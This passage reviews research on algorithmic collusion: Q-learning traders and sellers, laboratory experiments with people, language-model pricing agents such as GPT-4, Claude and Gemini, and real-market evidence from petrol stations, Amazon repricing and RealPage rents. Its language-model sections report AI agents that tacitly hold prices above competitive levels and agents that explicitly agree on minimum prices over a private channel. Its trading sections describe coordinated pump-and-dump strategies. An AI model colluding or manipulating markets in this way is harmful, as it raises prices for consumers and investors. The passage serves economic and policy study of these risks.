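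However, a high profit gain is weak evidence of a bias towards small orders, because the 15 possible orders run only from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive amount. Under the model's profit formula, two speculators choosing among them at random would have a profit gain of 0.68, so learners that could not tell the orders apart would appear strongly collusive. The gains near 0.9 indicate a bias, but those around 0.6 or 0.7 do not.

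The profit gain is lowest at intermediate noise levels. At these levels, prices are too noisy for triggers to work well, but profits are still clear enough for the speculators to learn that larger orders earn more. Dou and colleagues report some excess profit at every noise level. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein describes the middle range as having no collusion.

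### Who pays, and does efficiency matter?

The two speculators together earned about 108 per round, or 54 each, at both noise levels. At low noise, all of it came from the insensitive investors. At high noise, 88 came from them and 20 from noise traders. Dou and colleagues conclude that collusion through learning bias also profits from trading against noise traders. But the pricing formula implies that noise traders lose 100²/500 = 20 whether the speculators collude or compete, because their own orders move the price against them. The extra profit from holding back comes from the insensitive investors at both noise levels.

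According to the theory, price triggers should also fail when there are few insensitive investors, even if noise is low. The market maker then sets the price close to its forecast of the value, so a speculator can profit only by hiding its orders from the market maker among the noise. This also hides them from the other speculator.

The simulations barely test this prediction. Dou and colleagues reduced ξ from 500 to 5 and found that the other speculator no longer responded to an aggressive trade. But under their pricing formula, the market maker's forecast still has a weight of only 0.1/25.1, or 0.4 percent, in the price. The main change is that the speculators' orders become a hundred times smaller while the noise stays the same. The missing response may therefore be another effect of noise.

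They also varied the number of speculators from two to nine. At low noise, the profit gain fell once there were four or more, as the theory predicts. At high noise, they report that it rose and call this consistent with the theory, although their proposition predicts a fall.

### Planning a bubble together

Speculators who hold back keep the price too close to its average. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study, also with Goldstein and Ji, in which speculators push the price beyond the asset's value. The market includes positive-feedback investors, who follow trends, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against mispricing. After good news, the speculators carry out a pump-and-dump together, buying heavily at the same time and selling to the feedback investors as the price falls back. After bad news, they do the reverse.

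Single learning agents had already found ways to profit from a price they had moved, but here several agents have to keep to the same plan, and each can gain by leaving early. In a made-up example, two speculators hold 10 shares each, the price has reached 112 dollars, and every 10 shares sold lower it by 4 dollars. If both sell together, they receive an average of 108 dollars a share. If one sells a round earlier, it averages 110 and the other 106, so the first gains 20 dollars in total and the other loses 20. Dou identifies this incentive to sell early as one of two obstacles to the plan. The other is that deviations are difficult to punish when no large bubble has formed, presumably because there is then little profit for the others to take away.

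The two studies also use different learning methods. Goldstein calls the first study's method reactive Q-learning, because the algorithm only responds to past outcomes. In the second study, the speculators have an explicit planning module that helps them anticipate how current trades will affect later market conditions. This matters for a bubble because the early steps are costly, since a speculator has to buy above the asset's value. A learner that corrects one estimate at a time must trace the eventual profit back through every step. The reactive learners did not produce the same price path, which suggests that planning was important.

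Goldstein reports that the planning speculators amplified a rise in value, then let the price return to that value, and that prices became more volatile. According to Dou, the speculators learned compounded price-trigger rules, and they converged on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. Neither quantifies the speculators' profits or the increase in volatility, so the effect can't be compared with the 9 or 10 percent gain in the first study. The result also depends on investors continuing to follow trends while losing money to the speculators. It would be useful to test whether it holds when those investors can change strategy, as Wang and colleagues let their background traders do in response to spoofing.

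### Market makers and wide spreads

Market makers can collude by keeping the spread wide. Rama Cont and Wei Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning and obtained spreads above the competitive level. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) treats such results as tacit collusion and looks for similar behaviour between two traders who each have a large order to execute.

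*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) also finds that independent Q-learners can cooperate without communicating, but under stag-hunt payoffs. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, so neither player gains by deviating. The learners only have to find the better of two stable outcomes, which is easier than sustaining a wide spread that each could profitably undercut.

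Learning bias may also keep spreads wide. In workshop comments on Dou and colleagues' first study, Yang (2025) suggests that Q-learners generally prefer safe choices to risky ones. He cites work by Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo, in which Q-learning market makers facing better-informed traders do not undercut each other.

Simulated market makers do not always learn to keep spreads wide. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one type of agent captured most of the orders from its rival while narrowing the average spread. The two were in a zero-sum setting, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, so they could not jointly gain from a wide spread. The result is therefore weak evidence about market makers that are each rewarded for their own profit.

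The tick size also affects spreads, and Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and José Penalva have studied its role in collusion between learning algorithms. Some of the effect occurs without learning. Suppose two market makers have no costs and share trades equally when they quote the same price, but otherwise the better quote gets every trade. If both quote three ticks from the true value, each earns an average of 1.5 ticks per trade, and either could earn 2 by undercutting by one tick. If both quote two ticks from the value, each earns 1 and would still earn 1 by undercutting, so neither has a reason to move. A tick of one cent can therefore keep quotes two cents from the value without collusion, while a tick of a tenth of a cent can keep them only 0.2 cents away. Experimenters have to allow for this before attributing a wide spread to learning.

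### Do algorithms behave the same outside the laboratory?

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms raise fewer doubts about external validity (whether results hold outside the experiment) than experiments on people. His reason is that people may act differently in a laboratory, whereas algorithms have no awareness of being in an experiment. He concludes that the results are quite credible as evidence about real financial markets.

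The first part of the argument is correct for these learners, because a Q-table contains prices, values and orders, and nothing that could distinguish a test from a real market. But external validity also depends on whether the market, the rivals and the training resemble real ones, and the experiments are weaker on these points. Dou and colleagues describe their first study as qualitative and as a proof of concept.

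The simulations differ from real markets partly in the length of training. At one round a second, nonstop, 20 million rounds would take almost eight months and 50 billion would take about 1,600 years. Yang doubts that firms train offline for so long, and points out that market conditions would vary widely between episodes. In the simulations, the distribution of values, the noise level and the insensitive investors' demand never change. The low-noise results also depend on tuning, with the average profit gain ranging from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the combinations of learning rate and exploration that Dou and colleagues tried.

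The speculators also share one algorithm with the same settings, and train together. Dou and colleagues consider this realistic because trading firms often build on similar underlying models. When the researchers gave the two speculators different learning rates, the pair still earned substantial excess profits at both noise levels. But those pairs had also trained together. In the pricing game, sellers that had adapted closely to one partner lost most of their collusive profit when they met another.

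Firms also have a reason to choose software with a lower learning rate. At high noise, a speculator with a low rate suffers less from the bias and does well against one with a high rate. If both use the lowest rate, most of the excess profit disappears. To address this, Dou and colleagues let the learners choose their own learning rates, and the pairs can settle on high rates that keep profits up. But these learners, too, chose while training together, whereas competing firms choose their software separately.

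Pairing speculators from different training runs would show how much their collusion depends on having trained together. Speculators with a learning bias place small orders whatever the other does, so they should continue to do so with a new partner, at least until one firm installs a better learning algorithm. Collusion based on price triggers is more likely to break down, as in the pricing game, because speculators from different runs may not treat the same prices as normal.

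## Experiments with people and with language models

After training, a pricing agent may compete with people. It matters for policy whether algorithms collude more than the people they replace, and some experiments have measured this by putting people and Q-learners in the same market. Other experiments have used language models to set prices. These models start with knowledge about markets that a Q-learner has to acquire by trial and error.

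### People and trained Q-learners in one market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, the economist Tobias Werner used a market simple enough to explain to volunteers. Two or three sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. The monopoly price is therefore 4, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price.

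He first trained Q-learners against each other, much as Calvano and colleagues had. He then selected the rule that best combined high profit with resistance to exploitation, reasoning that a firm would do the same. The rule, a version of win-stay, lose-shift, charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. It did not learn further during the experiment.

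In 2021, 313 people took part online. Most of them set prices, and the rest simply received the profits of an algorithm, so that cheating the algorithm still meant taking money from somebody. Each person who set prices played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new human rivals each time and no communication. They knew which sellers were algorithms but not what rule the algorithms followed. The average prices, over all three games where people took part, were:

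| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

People got better at colluding with practice. Pairs of people charged 2.14 on average in their first game and 2.84 in their third, and trios went from 1.57 to 2.40. By the third game, trios of people charged about as much as trios of algorithms, although this comparison is based on only seven independent groups of people. Pairs of people never colluded as much as pairs of algorithms, and in the third game their collusion index was 0.61, against 0.99 for the algorithms.

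Replacing one of two people with the algorithm made no significant difference to the average price, but individual markets varied a lot because people responded to the algorithm differently. Werner estimates that by the third game, 61 percent of the people facing one algorithm always charged 4, 10 percent always charged 1, and 29 percent exploited it. These last people wait for a round in which both sellers charge 1, after which the algorithm returns to 4. They then charge 3 and sell to all sixty buyers, earning 180. In the next round both sellers charge 1, and the cycle starts again.

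Exploiting a single algorithm is a mistake, because the person earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, when cooperation would earn 120 every round. Against two algorithms, exploitation earns more than cooperation, with an average of 100 instead of 80. People did not respond much to this difference. Again, 29 percent exploited the algorithms, and cooperation was still the most common approach.

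### One algorithm among three sellers

In Werner's experiment, markets with two people and one algorithm had the lowest prices. In contrast, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* that adding one algorithm to a three-seller market raised prices significantly.

They programmed their algorithm to play a version of tit-for-tat rather than letting it learn a strategy. It charges the high price in the first round, then charges it with a probability equal to the share of rivals who did so in the previous round. Sellers could charge only 60 or 100, and they played three games of 20 to 24 rounds.

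The two algorithms differ most when one person cooperates and the other undercuts. In that case, Normann and Sternberg's algorithm charges the high price half the time, which gives the cooperating person some support. Werner's algorithm always charges the low price, and it cooperates only if both people charge 4 in the same round, which most of Werner's pairs failed to do. Normann and Sternberg's participants probably also found it easier to agree on a price because they had two to choose from instead of six.

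The firm that used the tit-for-tat algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, presumably because it sometimes charged the high price while a rival undercut it and took all the buyers. Every firm in the market gained from the algorithm, but a firm would prefer a competitor to install it. An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect in markets with four sellers.

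Normann and Sternberg also told some participants whether an algorithm was present and left others uncertain. Telling them made no significant difference to prices, so the algorithm's behavior mattered more than people's beliefs about it.

Software can influence prices even when people make the final decision. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* reports an experiment in which sellers in a laboratory market received non-binding price advice and took it into account. Advice based on a mild punishment for undercutting lowered prices, while advice based on an equilibrium strategy widened the range of outcomes and made some markets more collusive.

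### Do algorithms collude more than people?

In these experiments, Q-learners colluded more than people only when there were two sellers and both used Q-learners. With three sellers, this difference disappeared once people had some experience, and a single algorithm could raise or lower prices, depending on its rule.

Even in the two-seller result, the algorithms had far more practice than the people. At the learning settings Werner selected, an algorithm still chooses at random 1 percent of the time after about 460 million rounds. The people played 53 rounds in all. A firm could give its algorithm hundreds of millions of practice rounds only in an accurate simulation of its market.

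The algorithms in the algorithm-only markets had also trained together, which was essential to collusion in the standard market. Training together probably matters less in this market when there are two sellers. The 100 best two-seller rules, by Werner's criterion, were all the same version of win-stay, lose-shift, so two firms that trained and selected their software separately could well end up with compatible rules. Only 26 percent of the best three-seller rules were that version, and many of the others were specific to their training partners. The average price of 2.26 may therefore be too high for three algorithms that had not trained together.

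The laboratory could understate human collusion as well. The participants were strangers who earned about 11 euros each and could not talk, whereas managers may compete with each other for years and sometimes talk. Werner cites experiments in which communication greatly increased collusion among people.

### Sellers that already know about price wars

Developers train a language model to predict text and then to respond helpfully to instructions. When such a model sets prices, it usually doesn't learn the way a Q-learner does, because its weights don't change from round to round. It receives its instructions, the price history and its own earlier notes as text, and writes a reply that contains a price. It has already learned about demand, competitors and price wars in training, so it doesn't need a long period of costly experiments.

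Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard market for 300 rounds. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had a market to itself. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave itself notes for the next round. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, revealing the demand formula or disclosing that the rival was also a language model.

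Prices ended up above the competitive level. At one round an hour, 300 rounds would take less than two weeks, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would need 97 years to settle.

Small differences in the instructions affected how high prices went. One version encouraged the model to explore different strategies but told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier exploration and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Total profits came close to the monopoly level with the first version, and some sellers charged more than the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55.

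When Fish and colleagues asked models with either set of instructions whether undercutting usually increases sales, each answered yes in all 20 trials, so the reminder did not tell the model anything new. The wording evidently changed what the model gave weight to. Most firms would regard both versions as ordinary business instructions, and a firm that chose between them might not realize that its choice affected how strongly its software would collude.

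### What the written plans reveal

These sellers wrote down their plans, whereas a Q-learner stores only a table of numbers. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. These sentences were more common under the instructions that led to higher prices.

A written reason may not be the actual cause of a decision, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sellers' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the notes may also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them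 in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence prices, though the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Fish and colleagues also conclude that the sellers' behavior is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, because each tends to lower its price after the other does. The evidence for this is weaker. They estimated the response from ordinary price movements instead of forcing a price cut. Under the instructions that produced the higher prices, a seller responded in the next round by lowering its price by only about 10 percent of its rival's cut. The estimates imply that if the rival's cut were permanent, the seller would eventually lower its price by about 20 percent of that cut.

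Such a mild response would not deter undercutting in the standard market. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. The other would eventually come down to about 1.756, and the seller that cut its price would earn about 0.34 a round instead of 0.32. The response to a sudden, deliberate cut could be much stronger than this average. If it isn't, the sellers are avoiding price cuts to prevent price wars that would never have happened. That would resemble the self-confirming equilibrium that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest for Q-learners, except that the mistaken belief comes from the model's training rather than from unlucky experiments.

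### Four sellers, four model families

Real competitors may buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with the cheapest versions of four families: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a four-firm version of the standard market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each, with instructions adapted from the version that had produced the higher prices for GPT-4. In the markets with two models, each model ran two of the four sellers. The results for the last 50 rounds were:

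| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
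| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT markets had a negative profit gain because prices in 14 of the 20 runs drifted far above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, not because the sellers competed. In four of the Gemini runs, sellers made a similar mistake and kept charging 3.00, the price that every Gemini seller charged in the first round. By the demand formula, 93 percent of buyers buy nothing at that price, and each seller earns 0.03, less than half the competitive profit. The sellers nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Q-learners in the standard market cannot set prices this high, because the highest price available to them is just above the monopoly price.

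Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Across all runs, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, which is not a significant difference. Lee argues that the outcome depends on whether the market includes Gemini, which starts at the highest price. Prices then fall, but Gemini and Claude make few changes after about 30 rounds, so a market that starts high also tends to settle high. This explanation is plausible, but most differences between particular mixtures are too uncertain to establish individually, and Lee did not test the explanation directly by varying the opening prices, for example by forcing Gemini to open at 2.00.

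The model that kept prices high did not earn the most from them. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The Gemini sellers had a profit gain of 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek did better than every partner, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. (Lee reports the same order for markets with one of each, but there the figures put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

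The undercutting persisted because rivals seldom cut their prices in response. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had lost its place to a cheaper rival lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, down from 51 percent earlier. Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time. These models kept prices near the monopoly level with very little retaliation, although a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged 2.05 would have earned 0.34 instead of 0.20.

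The notes also complicate Fish and colleagues' explanation, because frequent mentions of price wars do not reliably indicate high prices. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53 percent of rounds and Claude sellers in 4 percent, yet Claude markets were far more collusive. DeepSeek sellers may have written about price wars because they were in them.

Lee calls collusion a property of the model, but "GPT" is too broad a name for the model tested. The GPT sellers were GPT-5 nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning. When Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller experiment in 2026 using GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, prices averaged 1.79 and the profit gain was 0.43.

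### When the sellers can talk

Fish and Lee's sellers could communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) briefly describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same costs and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

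The agents made an agreement, so their collusion was explicit rather than tacit. Such collusion is also much easier to recognise, because the agreement can be read. Fish and colleagues cite a similar result from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models colluded through the communication channels they had.

Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded after they could no longer communicate directly, by using a public list of prices to match one another to the penny. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs and products would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The account includes no comparison of the agents' prices with a competitive benchmark.

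### Auctions and trading

Language models can also keep prices down when they are buyers. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, where the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Competition would push both bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. Each bidder earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the value when the instructions emphasised the benefit of low bids, and 0.6 percent when they emphasised the chance of winning. If the bidders had colluded perfectly, each would have earned close to 50 percent.

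Agrawal and colleagues, whom Lee cites, study collusion between language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. These auctions are closer to a limit order book than the pricing games are. High prices in a pricing game are poor evidence about spoofing, because the sellers in the Fish and Lee experiments could not mislead buyers or withdraw a price after others had reacted to it. A language model told to maximise trading profit would not have to discover spoofing by trial and error, as Byrd's trader did, because descriptions of it are public. Many of those descriptions also explain that spoofing is illegal, and the pricing experiments do not show whether knowing how to spoof or knowing that it is illegal would influence the model's trades more.

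### What carries over from Q-learning

Language models also reach high prices without communicating, and they do so much faster. The model does not need to be particularly large. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion with an open model of 7 billion parameters, even when the sellers initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level.

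Random changes in demand seem to disrupt collusion less among language models than among Q-learners. GPT-4 sellers behaved much as before when Fish and colleagues added small demand shocks, and *Collusion Risks* found that noise, if anything, made collusion worse for buyers.

Having trained together is not as important for language models. Gemini and Claude sellers, whose models come from rival companies, reached the highest profits in Lee's study. Their similar training text may make it easier for them to settle on the same price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion still weakened when the two sellers differed, for instance in patience, but that a difference in model size alone could strengthen it because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

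The effect of patience is harder to compare between Q-learners and language models. Impatient Q-learners competed, but when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The GPT-4 sellers also wrote about price wars more often than before. However, a seller can prefer earlier profit and still have a discount factor of 0.9, at which the threat of a price war would sustain the monopoly price. The experiment therefore shows only that a vague instruction to discount the future is ineffective, and patience may still matter.

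The largest difference is that a sentence can change how a language model prices, whereas changing a Q-learner's behaviour requires a different reward, state or learning rule. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improved instructions made collusion more stable, and the effect carried over to markets with different settings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that telling sellers to avoid collusion weakened it. However, Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in a market where firms choose quantities. A written prohibition did not reduce collusion there, but outside enforcement did. A firm can easily add a ban to the instructions, but it would have to check the resulting prices to know whether the ban worked.

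## What has been observed in real markets

In real markets, researchers usually see only prices and have to infer what software is behind them. The evidence that algorithms set the prices is good, and the evidence that prices sometimes rose as a result is reasonable. The evidence that they rose because a learning agent had found out how to collude is much weaker, and several of the price rises have simpler explanations.

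### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to consumer apps. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that, according to the trade press, became widely available in 2017. Vendors advertise the software as using machine learning.

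No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week with the clearest sudden change in each of three measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sudden changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

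Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its business is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a head office does not base its decision on conditions at one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. A brand might have changed its pricing in other ways at the same time, but a second method, based on local broadband quality, gave similar, somewhat larger estimates.

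Higher margins could still come from better forecasts of demand or costs rather than weaker competition. Small local markets help to separate the two explanations. A station with no rival in its postcode can use better forecasts but has nobody to collude with, and these stations' margins did not change significantly. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 euro cents a litre, or about 38 percent, and prices rose by 4 cents.

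The estimates have changed between versions of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe a revised test in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four markers, including reactions to oil prices and local weather. The test classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters, and the estimated average rise in margins was 15 percent. In markets with two or three stations, the rise was almost 40 percent when all of them had adopted, although MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent. In the journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again find higher margins only where every station in a small market adopted.

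### Did the stations' software learn to collude?

In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing programs. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station undercut the cheaper one less often than before.

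The researchers used reaction speed as one marker of adoption, so the stations they class as adopters will tend to react faster. That explains part of this result, but not why only the reactions to price cuts changed or why margins rose.

The delay is harder to interpret. Ten price changes a day make 3,650 rounds in a year, whereas the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000. Frick notes that such gaps may weaken the empirical evidence as well as the simulations. Clark and Ershov report that vendors first train commercial programs on past prices and sales, which gives these programs a head start. But managers may also have taken a year to trust the software or find good settings for it. The data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for two stations that adopted the software in mid-2017.

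Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If both stations in a postcode had the same supplier, the high margins might reflect a common design or shared data rather than two independent programs learning to cooperate. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the data do not show which algorithm each station used, and suggest that competition authorities take a census. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study.

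A more recent rule in the same market shows that the timing of price changes can affect margins without any change of software. Since 1 April 2026, German stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule increased petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre and had no significant effect on diesel margins. The petrol estimate is larger than the one for two stations that both adopted pricing software, but the two are hard to compare because the rule took effect during an energy crisis.

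### Online sellers with faster software

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) also propose timing as a central reason for price differences between online shops. They recorded the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in the category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. The daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more. The fast retailers reacted quickly when a slower one changed its price.

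These differences in speed can raise prices without learning or collusion. In the market of Hansen and colleagues, each seller sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price), has no costs, and charges 0.40 under ordinary competition. Suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other's software responds almost at once with the most profitable price. If the slow seller charges p, the fast one charges about 0.27 + p/3.

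The slow seller therefore knows that its rival will follow any price cut, which makes cutting less attractive than when both set prices at the same time. Its best price is 0.457, and the fast seller then charges 0.419. The slow seller earns 0.146 and the fast one 0.158, compared with 0.144 each under ordinary competition. The fast seller chooses its response because it is the most profitable price at the time, not to punish its rival.

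Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers. It implies that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. These figures come from comparing the model with a hypothetical market in which all five set prices simultaneously, so they depend on the model being right.

The same theory suggests another possible explanation for the German results. It predicts higher prices when a fast station competes with a slow one, which Assad and colleagues did not find. But Brown and MacKay also show that prices can be high when both sellers commit to simple rules based on each other's prices, and they consider this a possible explanation for the results where both stations adopted pricing algorithms.

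Evidence from another petrol market supports the idea that a slower seller can soften competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) finds that margins rose after one retailer lost access to rapid, detailed data on its rivals' prices following an antitrust settlement. A retailer that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot match it quickly, and Byrne and colleagues argue that this effectively commits the retailer to its own price.

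A fast seller can raise prices further if it also commits to its pricing rule for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a theoretical paper, models a program that quickly undercuts its rival whenever the rival charges less than a target price. The rival then earns most by charging the target, even if it considers only current profit and cannot collude. In some cases the result is worse for consumers than collusion between the two. In the paper's simulations, a simple learning algorithm that has data only on its own prices and profits also ends up charging a high price because of the other seller's rule.

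### Repricing on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricing software, which changes a price automatically when a competitor's price changes. Brown and MacKay describe how such rules went wrong for two booksellers. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book's price reached nearly 24 million dollars.

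Repricing software usually lowers prices, at least initially. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff finds that sellers who begin to use it cut their prices by 17 percent on average, and that market prices fall by almost 10 percent. This is expected of rules that undercut the cheapest competitor by a cent.

Software companies responded to this undercutting with "resetting" strategies, which raise the price after it has fallen. Suppose two sellers undercut each other until both charge about 10 dollars, the lowest price their rules allow. One program then raises its price to 20 dollars overnight. The other, still set to undercut by a cent, goes up to 19.99, and prices slowly fall again. Both sellers earn more over the cycle than they would by staying at 10 dollars.

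When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A 9.7 percent fall followed by an 11.4 percent rise would leave prices almost where they began, although Musolff estimated the two effects separately and on different sets of products. His model of the cycles implies an average price at the monopoly level, so prices could rise considerably if more sellers used resetting, which was still rare in his data.

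These cycles look like those that Klein's Q-learners produced. On Amazon, however, the developers devised the strategy and built it into the product, so the sellers' programs did not have to learn to make the costly price jump.

### One program for many landlords

Competing American landlords often get their prices from the same company, RealPage. According to the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), landlords use RealPage's algorithm to price nearly one in four multifamily rentals. The software uses data from RealPage's customers to recommend a rent for each apartment, and property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of its recommendations.

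For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) hand-collected the dates on which management companies adopted pricing software and combined them with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They found both a benefit and a possible harm. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than comparable buildings. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The software evidently helped landlords follow the market.

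Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by asking whether rents fit landlords who maximise their own profit or the joint profit of everyone using the same software. In the standard pricing market, for example, suppose an outsider who does not know the sellers' costs sees both charge 1.925. Their unit cost would be 1.53 under the formula for independent sellers, p = cost + μ/(1 − q), and 1 under the formula for joint profit, p = cost + μ/(1 − 2q). The price alone fits both, but if the costs implied by the first formula were suspiciously high wherever neighbouring sellers used the same software, joint profit would be the better explanation.

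For the period before RealPage bought its main competitor, LRO, in December 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same product but found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The contrast is informative because a general rise in costs or demand would have affected both groups.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the average rent of the affected apartments by $25 a month in 2019. They report a total of about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year.

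Even if the estimate is right, the mechanism differs from the one in the Q-learning experiments. Two independent learners must each discover high prices and then not undercut each other, whether because they forgo the gain or fail to detect it. A vendor that advises both sellers can recommend the monopoly price without punishment or a learning period, by using the formula for joint profit instead of the one for independent sellers. A landlord can still undercut, but only by actively rejecting the recommendation.

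RealPage states that its software uses pooled, anonymised rents to help estimate how sensitive demand is to price. The software's advice would be competitive if it estimates demand for one building, and collusive if it estimates demand for all RealPage customers' buildings together. Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software and say it is unclear which of these it does.

Pooled data can change rents even without coordination, because each landlord knows more about demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating this effect from collusion, but its preliminary abstract gives no estimate. The US government sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025.

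### Batteries with the same bidding software

The most detailed evidence on how shared software behaves comes from Australia's electricity market. Large batteries store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, mostly in the evening. Each bid lists how much power a battery offers at each of ten prices. Bids are public and can change every five minutes. Software from Tesla and Fluence manages two thirds of the battery capacity for which the software provider is known.

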